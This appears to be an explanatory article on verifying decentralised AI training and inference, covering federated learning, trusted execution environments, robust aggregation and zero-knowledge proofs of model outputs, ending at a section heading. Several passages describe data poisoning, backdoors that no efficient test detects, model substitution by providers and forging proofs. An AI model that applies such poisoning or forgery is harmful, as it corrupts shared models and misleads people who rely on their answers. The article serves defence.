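# Zero-knowledge machine learning, trusted execution environments and Byzantine-robust aggregation: what each guarantees in decentralised AI

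## What can go wrong when many parties build or run an AI model

Zero-knowledge machine learning, trusted execution environments and Byzantine-robust aggregation are three techniques for limiting cheating in decentralised AI, where parties who do not trust one another train or run a model together. They do this because the data, the hardware and the finished model often have different owners. Hospitals hold patient records that they are not allowed to share, people rent spare graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation) to strangers, and companies sell answers from models that their customers never see. With many owners, no party can assume that the machines did the work they were given, as a firm training on its own data in its own data centre mostly can.

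Suppose ten hospitals want a model that spots pneumonia on chest X-rays. No hospital has enough images alone, and none is allowed to share them. They appoint a research institute to coordinate the training, and the institute rents a server from a cloud company. Later, a small clinic that took no part in the training buys the model's answers over the internet from a stranger who runs it on a GPU at home.

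### One round of federated learning

The hospitals can use federated learning, in which participants keep their data, compute changes to the model locally and send only those changes to be combined. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, introduced the method at Google, with phones in mind rather than hospitals. The model is a long list of numbers, its weights, and training means adjusting them until the model makes fewer errors. One round goes like this:

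1. The aggregator, the server that combines the contributions, sends the current weights $w_t$ to every hospital.
2. Each hospital $k$ splits its own images into small batches. For each batch $b$ it computes the gradient, the direction in which the error grows fastest, and takes a small step the other way: $w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla \ell(w; b)$. Here $\ell$ measures the error and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. A hospital may go through its whole collection several times.
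3. The hospital sends back its new weights $w_{t+1}^k$, or only the difference from $w_t$. This submission is its update.
4. The aggregator averages the results, giving more say to hospitals with more data:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

In the formula, $K$ is the number of hospitals, $n_k$ is the number of images at hospital $k$, and $n$ is the total number of images. The average becomes the starting point of the next round, and this repeats until the model stops improving. Ten hospitals can all take part in every round, but if the participants are phones, the server picks a random fraction of them each time.

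McMahan's team found that averaging the weights of two digit-recognition networks gave a bad model if the networks had started from different random weights, but a better model than either original network if they had started from the same ones. Federated averaging therefore starts all participants from the same weights each round. Because each participant trains for many steps between averages, the method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds of communication than averaging after every step.

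The formula does not check what the hospitals send, though, and each hospital reports its own count $n_k$. If ten hospitals hold 5,000 images each, each has a tenth of the weight in the average, but one that reports 50,000 instead gets more than half. McMahan and colleagues left participants that send corrupted updates outside the scope of their work and acknowledged that the method still requires some trust in the server. Updates can also reveal private data, even though the data stay at the hospital. In a simple text model that counts words, the gradient is non-zero exactly at the words a user has typed, so anyone who sees the update can read them off. Updates from larger models can leak data too, though less plainly.

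### Training on other people's GPUs

In other projects, the participants contribute hardware, and the training data are public web text. In *Covenant-72B*, Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 72 billion weights over ordinary internet connections. Anyone with at least eight high-end data-centre GPUs could take part. Each participant trained for 30 steps on text assigned to it, compressed the resulting change in the weights by a factor of more than 146 and uploaded it. The combining step is essentially the hospitals' formula, with $n_k/n$ replaced by $1/R$ for each of $R$ contributors, so that all contributors count equally.

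At least 70 different participants contributed over the whole run. In an average round, about 24 submitted updates, and a validator, a program that scores submissions, chose about 17 of those updates to include. Some of the rejected updates were low quality or looked like copies of other people's work.

*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) went further by splitting the model itself. Its 8.6-billion-weight model was divided into seven consecutive stages. Each contributor's machine held only one stage, so intermediate results passed between strangers' machines. The run lasted 40 days and used 330 machines, most of them with consumer GPUs. In this layout, a machine that cheats by returning false results spoils every batch that passes through it, whereas a hospital that sends a bad update spoils only one term in an average.

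### Buying answers from an unknown provider

Running a finished model to get an answer is called inference, and people can already pay to do it on strangers' machines. Tom's Hardware's *Startups want to rent your idle gaming PC for AI tasks* described two new marketplaces for this in September 2026, along with Salad, an established one that lists more than 60,000 consumer GPUs active each day.

The clinic sends an X-ray and gets back a probability of pneumonia, but it cannot see which model produced the number. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes the general problem, in which the provider has a financial reason to swap the advertised model for a cheaper one and the customer sees only questions and answers.

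*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of unofficial resellers of commercial models, provides some evidence on how often buyers get something other than the model they paid for. On a benchmark of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 83.82% through the official service and about 37% through each of the three resellers tested. The researchers also sent crafted questions to 24 of the resellers' access points and compared the replies with those of known models to try to identify the model behind each one. Eleven access points failed the test, and three more deviated substantially.

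These figures need careful interpretation because the resellers claim to pass on access to proprietary models rather than run an open model on a home GPU, and an unstable service can lower a score even if no model was swapped. Zhang and colleagues claim evidence of substitution only where the replies match a specific other model, and they call even that match probabilistic. For a clinic, the cause may matter less than the 47-point difference.

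### Who can cheat, and how

A hospital can poison the shared model, meaning corrupt it with malicious data or updates. It can relabel images, add doctored ones, or ignore its images and write an update by hand. Guo, Pietzuch and colleagues note in *Trustworthy AI using Confidential Federated Learning* that a participant can also choose its poison after seeing the intermediate models. A hospital that is lazy rather than malicious might send noise to get the finished model without doing the training. Computer scientists call a participant Byzantine if it may send anything at all and may collude with others.

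With plain averaging, a single Byzantine participant can move the average to any value it likes. Suppose the ten hospitals count equally and nine of them submit 1 for one of the model's weights. If the tenth submits 91, the average is 10.

As aggregator, the research institute could also leave out a hospital's update, alter it, apply a different rule from the agreed one, or send different models to different hospitals. It could study individual updates for what they reveal about patients. According to Guo and colleagues, participants rely on the aggregator to send them safe code, admit only trustworthy members and use the model only for agreed purposes, while the aggregator relies on participants for good data and honest training.

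The cloud company that owns the server has no role in the project, but its administrators may also be able to read the server's memory, including the updates and the model. Encrypting data on disk and on the network does not protect it while a program is using it. The Confidential Computing Consortium's *A Technical Analysis of Confidential Computing* (2023) calls the protection of data in use "the new frontier".

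The stranger who sells answers to the clinic holds several of these positions at once. He can serve a cheaper model, reuse an old answer or keep a copy of the X-ray. He can also copy the model's weights, which is a problem if the hospitals meant to keep the model private.

Testing the finished model catches only some of this. *SoK*, a survey of verifiable federated learning by Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues, cites a theoretical result that a dishonest trainer can plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for wrong answers) that no efficient test can detect. That is a strong reason to look for evidence about how the model was trained, as well as testing the model itself.

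### The properties at stake

Words like "trust" and "verifiability" cover at least five different properties, and a system can have any of them without the rest.

Correct execution means that the output is what the agreed program would produce on the stated inputs. An aggregator that drops a hospital's update violates this, as does a provider that runs a smaller model than the one agreed. Rizzini and colleagues divide correct execution in federated learning into seven separate claims.

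Confidentiality concerns who learns the images, the updates, the weights and the clinic's questions. A claim of confidentiality is incomplete unless it specifies from whom the information is hidden. Secure aggregation, for instance, is a protocol that lets the aggregator learn the sum of the updates but no single update. It does not hide the clinic's X-ray from the provider.

Freshness means that a result belongs to the current request or round. A hospital could resubmit its update from round 12 in round 40, along with the valid evidence that it computed that update correctly. The update would pass a check that covers only the computation. The usual remedy is to tie the evidence to the round's identifier and the model version the round started from, so that evidence from an earlier round fails the check.

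Limited influence is a bound on how far bad participants can move the shared model. The Covenant run partly did this by rescaling updates relative to their median size, so that no one could dominate by sending a very large update. In the example above, rescaling would limit the effect of the hospital that submits 91, but it would not stop a hospital from sending an update of ordinary size that points the wrong way.

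Availability means that the job finishes and the answers arrive. Machines fail even when they all have the same owner. Avraham and colleagues cite 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model. Their own run had 669 joins and 607 departures, and it continued because it could route work around missing machines. A project like this, which trains on public text, has little data to hide, so correct work and people leaving are bigger concerns. The hospitals have the opposite priorities, because they can wait a day for a broken server but cannot take back a leaked record.

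### What each technique promises and assumes

A zero-knowledge proof is data that one party, the prover, uses to convince another, the verifier, that a stated computation gave a stated result. Checking the proof takes far less work than redoing the computation. Soundness means that a prover with a realistic amount of computing power has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted, however it cheats. The proof is "zero knowledge" because it reveals nothing beyond the truth of the statement. A provider can therefore publish a commitment to a model, a short value that fixes the weights without revealing them, and later prove that an answer came from those weights. Using such proofs for AI models is called zero-knowledge machine learning, or zkML. Its security depends on cryptographic hardness, the assumption that certain mathematical problems are infeasible to solve, and in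 some proof systems also on an honest setup of the public parameters. The proof hides information from the verifier but not from the prover. *Privacy-Preserving Decentralized AI with Confidential Computing* (Lee, António and Khan, 2024), which proposes a competing design, objects that customers still have to send their data, such as a clinic's X-ray, in readable form to the machine that generates the proof.

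A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a hardware-isolated area of a machine, meant to protect code and data from the machine's operator. The *Technical Position Paper on Confidential Computing* (2025), from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, explains that the program works on unencrypted data inside the TEE, shielded from other software, and that the data are encrypted again when they leave for main memory. Through attestation, a signed hardware report of which code the TEE loaded, a distant user can check what is running before sending anything. This covers both confidentiality and correct execution, so the clinic could send its X-ray without showing it to the stranger. But the user must trust the chip maker, and the chip must be unbroken. *Confidential Computing* (Bertani et al.) compares four commercial designs, all of which leave out of scope architectural side channels (indirect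 leaks from the workings of the processor) and denial of service against the protected machine, which an operator can cause by switching it off. Attestation also only identifies the code, so someone must read the code to check that it does what the hospitals agreed on.

Robust aggregation replaces the plain average with a rule whose result stays close to the honest average when some updates are malicious. The simplest example is the median. If nine hospitals send 1 and a tenth sends 91, the median is still 1, so the tenth hospital's update has no effect. Robust aggregation limits the influence of malicious updates only if a majority of participants are honest. If six of the ten hospitals collude and send similar updates, the four honest ones look like the outliers, and a rule based only on the updates cannot distinguish the honest group. Honest updates must also be somewhat similar to one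 another. A children's hospital whose X-rays differ from everyone else's may send an honest update that looks suspicious. Robust aggregation doesn't hide anything from the aggregator, and the hospitals still need some reason to believe that the aggregator applied the rule.

Proofs and TEEs can show what a machine did with its inputs, but not whether those inputs were sound. A hospital could relabel 2,000 pneumonia images as healthy, commit to the altered collection, train on it exactly as agreed inside an attested TEE, and attach a valid proof that it followed the training procedure. Every check would pass, and the shared model would learn from the false labels. Guo and colleagues state that commitments do not stop participants from supplying bad data. They do stop a participant from changing its data once training has begun, which makes an attack harder because the poisoned data must work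 whatever the other hospitals contribute. Rizzini and colleagues conclude that poisoning remains possible even when a hospital proves both that it used the committed data and that it trained on them correctly.

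## How a zero-knowledge proof checks a neural network's output

With zkML, the stranger who sells diagnoses to the clinic attaches a proof to each answer. He proves a narrow claim: the weights behind this commitment, applied to this input, give this output. Suppose the ten hospitals that trained the model have published a commitment $C_W$ to its weights. The stranger, as the prover, must show that he knows weights $W$ for which

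$$\mathrm{Commit}(W) = C_W \quad\text{and}\quad F(W, x) = y$$

Here $x$ is the X-ray, $y$ is the answer, and $F$ is the model's architecture, the list of operations that turns weights and an input into an output. Language models usually draw each word at random, so *Sable* (Solberg, 2026) adds a random seed to $F$. The provider must not choose this seed, or it could steer the reply.

The clinic has to get $C_W$ from the hospitals. If the stranger supplied his own commitment, the proof would show only that he had used some model.

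### Completeness, soundness and zero knowledge

Completeness means that an honest prover with a true claim convinces the verifier, except perhaps with a tiny probability of failure.

Soundness, the protection against false claims, is slightly too weak for the clinic because it guarantees only that suitable weights exist. A commitment is far shorter than the weights, so many sets of weights share the same commitment, even though nobody can feasibly find two of them. The clinic therefore needs proof that the prover knows suitable weights. This stronger property, knowledge soundness, means that an algorithm called an extractor could recover the weights from any prover that succeeds.

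The definition of zero knowledge uses another imaginary algorithm, the simulator. It receives only the public statement ($C_W$, $x$ and $y$) and produces fake proofs that no efficient verifier can tell from real ones. Since the simulator never had the weights, a real proof reveals nothing useful about them. Soundness still holds because the simulator has a power that real provers lack, such as choosing the verifier's random questions in advance.

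These are properties of a protocol on paper, and the software may not match it. In November 2026, Anthropic's Frontier Red Team and outside collaborators released a prototype called FlashProve. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and prove that each response came from it. The team proved completeness, soundness and zero knowledge in Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs. But Pogorelec's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the running code all describe the same system, so someone still has to compare them by hand.

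### What can stay hidden

In the clinic's purchase, the weights stay hidden and the clinic already knows the input and the output. A commitment can also replace $x$ or $y$ in the public statement, which hides the input or output from the verifier. For example, a hospital could prove to an insurer that an agreed model flagged a patient's scan without showing the insurer the scan. The prover normally still sees the weights, input and output.

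The architecture is usually public. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) assume in *zkLLM* that developers describe it in technical reports and keep only the trained weights secret. That is not always enough for commercial models, and Song (2026) lists in *FlashProve-Next* what else a closed provider would want to hide: the number of layers, their width, the number format, instructions added to the customer's prompt, and the model's private reasoning.

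Some systems leave out zero knowledge. Solberg's Sable reveals intermediate values from the calculation, which does no harm if the weights are public. Solberg estimates that about 20,000 such proofs would leak a closed model's weights.

### From decimals to integers modulo a prime

Proof systems calculate in a finite field. The simplest kind consists of the integers from 0 to $p-1$ for some prime $p$, with every result reduced to its remainder after division by $p$. With $p = 101$, $66 + 76 = 142$ becomes 41. Fields are useful here because two different polynomials of degree $d$ agree at no more than $d$ points. If a prover substitutes a false polynomial for the true one, a check at a random point will very probably expose it, provided the field is large. Most of the checks below use this fact.

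Neural networks normally use floating-point numbers, which a computer rounds after every operation, so the result depends on the order of operations. On most computers, $(0.1+0.2)+0.3$ and $0.1+(0.2+0.3)$ differ in the last digit. Solberg notes that the order on a GPU changes with the software and with how many requests the GPU handles at once. If this changes one token (a word or piece of a word) in a language model's output, everything after it changes too. A proof needs a function with one right answer, so the provider first converts the model to integers.

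Qu, Sun and colleagues, in *zkGPT*, represent a real number $x$ by an integer $q$ with

$$x = S(q - z)$$

where $S$ is a scale and $z$ is the integer that stands for zero. Take $S = 1/16$ and $z = 0$. An input of 0.5 becomes 8 and a weight of −0.75 becomes −12. Their product is −96, in units of $1/256$, so the prover divides by 16 to return to the original scale and gets −6, which stands for −0.375. When the division leaves a remainder, the prover has to round, and the proof has to cover the rounding.

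A field has no negative numbers, so −6 becomes $101 - 6 = 95$. This works as long as all values stay between −50 and 50. The intermediate product −96 is outside that range and equals 5 modulo 101, so the proof could not distinguish it from a genuine 5. Solberg warns that an equation that holds modulo $p$ but not for ordinary integers lets a prover change the computation and still pass. zkLLM and zkGPT avoid the problem by using primes of roughly 255 bits, larger than any value in the calculation. Sable uses a 31-bit prime because arithmetic with small numbers is faster. In Sable, a sum of $2^{15}$ products of 8-bit integers can already reach $2^{29}$, so every equation also needs a proof that its two sides stay below $p$.

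The conversion also changes the model. On a standard text collection, Solberg's integer version of a 32-billion-weight language model had the same most likely next token as the original at 86.3% of positions. The integer versions of two newer models scored within 1.7 percentage points of the originals on tests of general knowledge and school mathematics, so a different token doesn't have to mean a worse answer. But the proof covers only the integer model, so a provider that wants its proofs to cover the answers its customers receive must serve them that version.

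Song considers this a basic flaw. If a provider serves the ordinary floating-point model but proves the integer one, the two will sometimes choose different tokens, and an honest provider then can't give a proof. Whether they differ depends on hidden values inside the model, so each refusal also reveals a little of the information that zero knowledge was meant to protect. Song's alternative checks random samples of the floating-point calculation and accepts results within a rounding tolerance, which makes the claim weaker. At the default settings, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass.

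### Committing to the weights

A commitment must be binding, meaning that nobody can later open it to different weights. If the weights are secret, it must also be hiding. A cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint of a file, is binding, and mixing random values into the file before hashing can make it hiding too.

A plain hash is awkward in a proof, however, because checking it means processing all the weights again, so proof systems usually use polynomial commitments instead. The prover treats the list of weights as a polynomial, commits to it, and can later reveal its value at any chosen point and prove that the value is correct.

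The usual polynomial is the multilinear extension. For a list of two numbers, $v_0$ and $v_1$, it is

$$\tilde v(x) = (1-x)\,v_0 + x\,v_1$$

At $x = 0$ this gives $v_0$, at $x = 1$ it gives $v_1$, and elsewhere in the field it gives a mixture of both. A list of four numbers needs two variables, and a list of $2^\ell$ numbers needs $\ell$ variables, one for each binary digit of a position in the list. If two lists differ anywhere, their extensions differ at nearly every point of a large field, so one value at a random point works as a fingerprint of the whole list.

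Sable commits to the weights with a Merkle tree, which hashes data in blocks and then hashes the hashes together until one value remains. Sable adds no random values, so anyone with a published model can recompute the commitment. The same commitment can be used for any number of proofs. FlashProve's commitment hides the weights, but according to Pogorelec, the provider has to commit again after about 16 million requests.

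### Checking a matrix product

Most of a neural network's computation is multiplying matrices of data by matrices of weights. Multiplying two $n \times n$ matrices by the schoolbook method takes about $n^3$ multiplications, but checking a claimed product with Freivalds' algorithm takes only about $3n^2$. To test whether $C = AB$, the verifier picks a random vector $r$ and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, which only requires multiplying matrices by vectors.

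Let all arithmetic be modulo 101, and take

$$A=\begin{pmatrix}1&2\\3&4\end{pmatrix},\quad B=\begin{pmatrix}5&6\\7&8\end{pmatrix},\quad C=\begin{pmatrix}19&22\\43&50\end{pmatrix},\quad r=\begin{pmatrix}3\\5\end{pmatrix}$$

Then $Br = (45, 61)$ and $A(Br) = (167, 379)$, which reduces to $(66, 76)$. The product $Cr$ is also $(66, 76)$, so $C$ passes. If a cheating prover raises the last entry of $C$ from 50 to 51, $Cr$ becomes $(66, 81)$, and the verifier rejects it.

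The false matrix differs from the true one only in its last entry, by 1, so $Cr$ is off by the second entry of $r$. The error goes undetected only if that entry is 0, which happens with probability $1/101$. Any other error goes undetected with probability at most $1/p$, because the error matrix has at least one non-zero row, and the product of that row and a random vector is 0 with probability $1/p$.

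The prover must not know $r$ before it fixes $C$. If it knew that $r$ would be $(3, 5)$, it could add 5 to the 43 and subtract 3 from the 50. The changes would cancel, since $5 \cdot 3 - 3 \cdot 5 = 0$, and the false matrix with bottom row $(48, 47)$ would pass the check.

The clinic can't use Freivalds' check directly, since it would need to read the secret weights in $B$. Wang (2025), in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models*, places a related check inside a general-purpose zero-knowledge proof. For an input matrix $X$ with $a$ rows, a weight matrix $W$ with $b$ columns and a claimed product $Y$, a random number $z$ collapses the whole product into one equation:

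$$\sum_{i,j} z^{ib+j}\, Y_{i,j} = \sum_{k} \Big(\sum_i z^{ib} X_{i,k}\Big)\Big(\sum_j z^{j} W_{k,j}\Big)$$

With the matrices above and $z = 2$, both sides equal 635, which is 29 modulo 101. If the inner dimension is $n$, the proof must cover on the order of $an + nb$ operations instead of $anb$. Wang uses the same kind of fingerprint to check that each layer's input is identical to the previous layer's output.

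### The sumcheck protocol

zkLLM, zkGPT, DeepProve and Sable all rely on the sumcheck protocol, with which a prover convinces a verifier of the value of a long sum while the verifier does very little of the adding. A matrix product fits this form. If $A$, $B$ and $C$ are $n \times n$ matrices with $n = 2^\ell$, and $\tilde A$, $\tilde B$ and $\tilde C$ are their multilinear extensions, then $C = AB$ means that for every $s$ and $t$

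$$\tilde C(s,t) = \sum_{k \in \{0,1\}^\ell} \tilde A(s,k)\, \tilde B(k,t)$$

Here $s$ takes the place of the row number and $t$ of the column number, and $k$ runs over the $n$ positions at which a row of $A$ meets a column of $B$, written in binary. The prover commits to the matrices first. The protocol then goes like this:

1. The verifier picks random points $s$ and $t$. The prover states $v_0$, the value of $\tilde C(s,t)$.
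2. In round $i$, the prover sends a quadratic polynomial $g_i(x)$. This is the sum with the $i$-th digit of $k$ left open as $x$, the earlier digits replaced by the verifier's earlier random numbers, and the later digits summed over 0 and 1.
3. The verifier checks that $g_i(0) + g_i(1) = v_{i-1}$. It then picks a random number $\rho_i$, sends it to the prover and sets $v_i = g_i(\rho_i)$ as the claim for the next round.
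4. After $\ell$ rounds there is nothing left to sum. The prover opens its commitments at one point each, and the verifier checks that $v_\ell = \tilde A(s,\rho)\,\tilde B(\rho,t)$, where $\rho$ is the list of all the random numbers.

The $2 \times 2$ matrices above need only one round. If $s = 3$ and $t = 5$, then $\tilde C(3,5) = 166$, which is 65 modulo 101. The prover sends $g(x) = (7+x)(10+2x) = 70 + 24x + 2x^2$. The verifier checks that $g(0) + g(1) = 70 + 96 = 166$, as claimed. It then picks $\rho = 4$ and computes $g(4) = 198$, which is 97 modulo 101. The commitments open to $\tilde A(3,4) = 11$ and $\tilde B(4,5) = 18$, whose product is also 198.

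Suppose the prover instead uses the false matrix with 51 in the corner. Its claim for $\tilde C(3,5)$ becomes 181, or 80 modulo 101. The true polynomial adds up to 65, so the prover has to send a different one that adds up to 80, such as $70 + 39x + 2x^2$. At $\rho = 4$ this gives 56 instead of 97, and the last check fails.

A false quadratic can agree with the true one at no more than two points, so a cheat survives each round with probability at most $2/|\mathbb{F}|$, where $|\mathbb{F}|$ is the number of elements in the field. Over all $\ell$ rounds, the probability that a cheat goes undetected is at most $2\ell/|\mathbb{F}|$. The opening step adds at most another $2\ell/|\mathbb{F}|$, the chance that a false $C$ matches the true product at the random point $(s,t)$. For matrices with 4,096 rows and columns, $\ell$ is 12 and the total is at most $48/|\mathbb{F}|$.

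In a field of $2^{31}$ elements, that is about one chance in 45 million, which is too high when the prover can keep trying. Sable therefore does most of its arithmetic in the small field but draws the random numbers for its sumchecks from a larger field built from it, with about $2^{124}$ elements. Solberg puts the error of the complete protocol, including the commitments, at $2^{-103}$.

The verifier carries out 12 short rounds in the sumcheck, whereas the multiplication itself takes 69 billion steps by the schoolbook method. The prover does more work than the verifier, and *Sparsity-Aware Protocol for ZK-friendly ML Models* (Li, Liang and Dong) describes the standard way to organise it. The prover keeps a table of values and, after each random number $\rho_i$, merges the entries in pairs, replacing $u$ and $v$ with $(1-\rho_i)u + \rho_i v$. The table halves every round, so the prover's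 total work is a small multiple of the table's original length.

Sumcheck on its own is not zero-knowledge. The 18 in the example is a combination of the entries of $B$, and enough such numbers would reveal the weights. Zero-knowledge versions add random masks to the messages or keep the values inside commitments.

After the first layer, each layer's input matrix $A$ is the output of the layer before. The GKR protocol, which Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum designed, uses this to chain sumchecks. Each sumcheck turns a claim about a layer's output into a claim about its input, which is also a claim about the previous layer's output. This continues backwards through the network until the claim is about the X-ray, which the clinic has and can use to check the claim itself.

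### Lookup arguments for everything else

Between the matrix products, networks apply functions that are not built from additions and multiplications. The simplest is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. A finite field has no "less than", so calculating ReLU directly would require splitting every number into bits. With a lookup argument, the prover instead supplies the outputs and shows that every input-output pair appears in a public table of correct pairs. A random number $\gamma$ merges each pair $(u, v)$ into a single value $u + \gamma v$, so the prover only has to show that every merged value also occurs among the merged table entries.

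Sun and colleagues do this with an identity called LogUp, due to Ulrich Haböck. Let $S_1, \dots, S_D$ be the values that the prover looked up and $T_1, \dots, T_N$ the distinct entries of the table. Every $S_i$ is in the table if and only if there are numbers $m_j$ such that

$$\sum_{i=1}^{D} \frac{1}{X + S_i} = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \frac{m_j}{X + T_j}$$

An honest prover sets $m_j$ to the number of times it looked up entry $j$. If the table is $0, 1, 2, 3$ and the prover looked up $1, 3, 1$, both sides equal $2/(X+1) + 1/(X+3)$. A value of 5, which is not in the table, would add the term $1/(X+5)$ on the left, and no choice of the $m_j$ can produce that term on the right.

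The verifier tests the identity at one random point $\beta$, where a false identity passes with probability at most about $(D+N)/|\mathbb{F}|$. The prover commits to all the fractions $1/(\beta+S_i)$ and $1/(\beta+T_j)$ and uses sumcheck to show that each fraction is a correct inverse and that the two sides of the identity have the same total.

The identity can fail in small fields. Modulo 101, a prover that looks up the false value 5 exactly 101 times adds $101/(X+5)$, which is zero, so the false value disappears from the sum. This matters in practice because Solberg counts $7 \times 10^{11}$ lookups in one pass over 16,384 tokens, hundreds of times more than Sable's prime of about $2 \times 10^9$. Sable splits the lookups into groups of at most $2^{30}$ and gives each group its own counts.

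Tables can also become too big, since one covering every 32-bit input would have over four billion rows. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) describes the common remedy of splitting a number into digits and looking up each digit in a small table. zkGPT uses Lasso, a lookup scheme that does this for tables with a regular structure. Four tables of 256 entries can then replace one with $2^{32}$.

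The prover can also use lookups to show that a number lies in a range, which it needs for rounding and division. Qu and colleagues have the prover supply the result as "advice" and prove only that it is right. To prove that $22/7$ rounds to 3, for example, the prover need only show that $2 \cdot 22 - 2 \cdot 7 \cdot 3 = 2$ is in the range from −7 to 6. It does this by finding both $2 - (-7) = 9$ and $6 - 2 = 4$ in a table of the numbers from 0 to 13. If it claimed 4 instead, the expression would be −12, and $-12 - (-7) = -5$ is 96 modulo 101, which is not in the table. Earlier systems simulated division and exponentials step by step, using hundreds or thousands of constraints for each operation.

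Normalisation, which rescales a layer's values to a standard size, works in a similar way. The version in many recent language models divides each value by the root mean square, the square root of the average of the squares. For example, the squares of 3, −4, 5 and 2 add up to 54. In Wang's integer version, the prover supplies a quotient of 13 and a remainder of 2, since $54 = 13 \cdot 4 + 2$, and claims a root of 3. After adding 1 to the quotient to avoid dividing by zero, the verifier needs to know only that $3^2 \le 14 < 4^2$, which rules out any other whole-number root.

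Softmax takes more effort. It turns a row of scores $z_1, \dots, z_n$ into positive weights that add up to 1 by computing $e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Each weight depends on the whole row, so a table would need an entry for every possible row. Sun and colleagues avoid this by subtracting from every score a constant $\hat z$ chosen so that the exponentials of the shifted scores add up to 1. This removes the division, and each exponential depends on only one number. For the scores 2 and 1, $\hat z$ is about 2.313. The shifted scores are about −0.313 and −1.313, and their exponentials are about 0.731 and 0.269, the same weights softmax gives.

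The prover then splits each shifted score into digits. In steps of $1/256$, −1.313 rounds to −336, and $336 = 256 + 80$, so its exponential is $e^{-256/256} \cdot e^{-80/256}$. Two tables of 256 entries can therefore replace one of 65,536. The prover also proves that each row adds up to 1, apart from rounding. A wrong $\hat z$ would fail that test, so the prover doesn't have to show how it found $\hat z$.

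### Replacing the verifier's questions with hashes

So far the verifier has had to be online to pick random numbers. This is impractical for a provider with many customers, and it convinces only the party that picked them. The Fiat-Shamir transform removes the conversation. Each time the protocol calls for a random number, the prover computes one by hashing everything up to that point:

$$\rho_i = H(C_W, x, y, \text{all messages so far})$$

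The prover writes all its messages into one file. The clinic recomputes the hashes, makes the same checks as before, and can pass the file on for anyone else to check. Qu and colleagues consider this an advantage over another family of proof systems, which need a live verifier and exchange gigabytes of data with it.

The security argument relies on the random-oracle model, which treats the hash function as a source of truly random answers. The prover can't choose a convenient $\rho_i$, because any change to an earlier message changes the hash unpredictably. The hash must cover the whole statement and every message. Otherwise, the prover would again know $r = (3,5)$ before fixing $C$. Attackers have forged proofs in implementations that left something out of the hash.

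The transform also lets a cheating prover retry in private. It can alter a message slightly, hash again, and repeat until it gets random numbers that let a false proof pass. With an error of $1/101$, that takes about a hundred attempts. Song therefore aims to keep the chance that any false proof is accepted over a provider's whole lifetime to at most $2^{-40}$, even after $2^{64}$ hash computations. Sable also slows retries by requiring about a billion hash attempts before the prover learns which parts of its commitment it must open.

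### How zkLLM, zkGPT and DeepProve combine the parts

A transformer, the architecture behind today's language models, processes a text as a list of tokens. In every layer, a step called attention lets each token draw on others. For each token the model computes a query, a key and a value, collects them in matrices $Q$, $K$ and $V$, and calculates

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt d}\right) V$$

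where $d$ is the length of a query. Ordinary matrix products, normalisation and a smooth relative of ReLU make up the rest of the layer.

zkLLM handles attention in the order of the formula. It proves $QK^\top$ with sumcheck, then the softmax with the shifted scores and digit tables, and then the product with $V$ with another sumcheck. The other non-linear functions go through the same LogUp-based lookups, which Sun and colleagues designed so that thousands of GPU cores can work on them in parallel. Their system handles models of up to 13 billion weights. Solberg objects that zkLLM and zkGPT both approximate the non-linear functions without fixing exactly which integer result is correct. If more than one result satisfies the constraints, a prover has some freedom to choose between them. In Sable, every operation has exactly one acceptable output.

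zkGPT targets GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. It sends matrix products to a special sumcheck that Justin Thaler designed, other additions and multiplications to GKR, and exponentials and range checks to Lasso. In standard GKR, a layer can read only from the layer before it, so the prover would have to pass the weights along through the whole network. zkGPT uses a variant in which any layer can read directly from the committed input.

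Range checks for rounding are a bottleneck in this design, and Qu and colleagues ease this bottleneck in two ways. The prover merges two consecutive rounding steps into one without losing precision. It also stores every rounded result as advice at the start. Because the advice already contains layer 12's inputs, the prover can prove layer 12 without waiting for layer 11, and the processor can work on many layers at once.

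*DeepProve* (Gailly, Hishon-Rezaizadeh and colleagues, 2026) also combines sumcheck with lookups. It covers all the operations of GPT-2 and of Google's newer Gemma 3, which uses a different form of attention and normalisation and encodes word positions by rotating vectors. Gailly and colleagues present it as the first efficient proof system for a complete reply. They describe zkGPT as a partial implementation for a single token and zkLLM as limited to components such as softmax, but Sun and colleagues say zkLLM proves the entire inference process. The two groups seem to mean different things by inference, since one run of a model yields one new token and a reply may need hundreds of runs.

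A language model generates text by running on the prompt, choosing a token, adding it to the text and running again. A proof that copied this loop would process the whole text again at every step, which adds up to about 500,000 token positions for a 1,000-token reply, not counting the prompt. Real systems avoid the repetition by keeping earlier results in memory, but proving memory operations takes a lot of computation.

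DeepProve checks the finished sequence in one pass instead of repeating the generation token by token. One pass over the prompt and reply gives the model's prediction at every position, because each prediction depends only on the tokens up to that point. If the prompt is "The scan shows" and the reply is "no sign of pneumonia", the proof must establish that the model chooses "no" after "shows", "sign" after "no", and so on. For a 1,000-token sequence, the prover processes 1,000 positions rather than about 500,000.

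A customer needs to know how much of a reply a proof covers. Solberg notes that, by default, a FlashProve proof checks only one token, the one most likely to follow the text so far. An optional setting checks every token of a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve does not check random sampling, and it accepts a reply that the provider cut short as a valid shorter reply. Sable's proofs include the rule for when to stop, so a provider can't save money by ending a reply early.

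## What proofs of inference and of training cost

Checking a proof takes the clinic seconds, but producing one takes the provider much longer than running the model. *Speaking at AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a researcher's summary of a May talk on proofs of inference, puts the overhead at more than 1,000 times plain inference. By November, two systems had brought it below 100 times for large language models. Proofs of training are much less developed. They cover single training steps of small models or of fine-tuning, and a proof for the whole training run of a leading model has so far only been proposed.

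### Where the time goes

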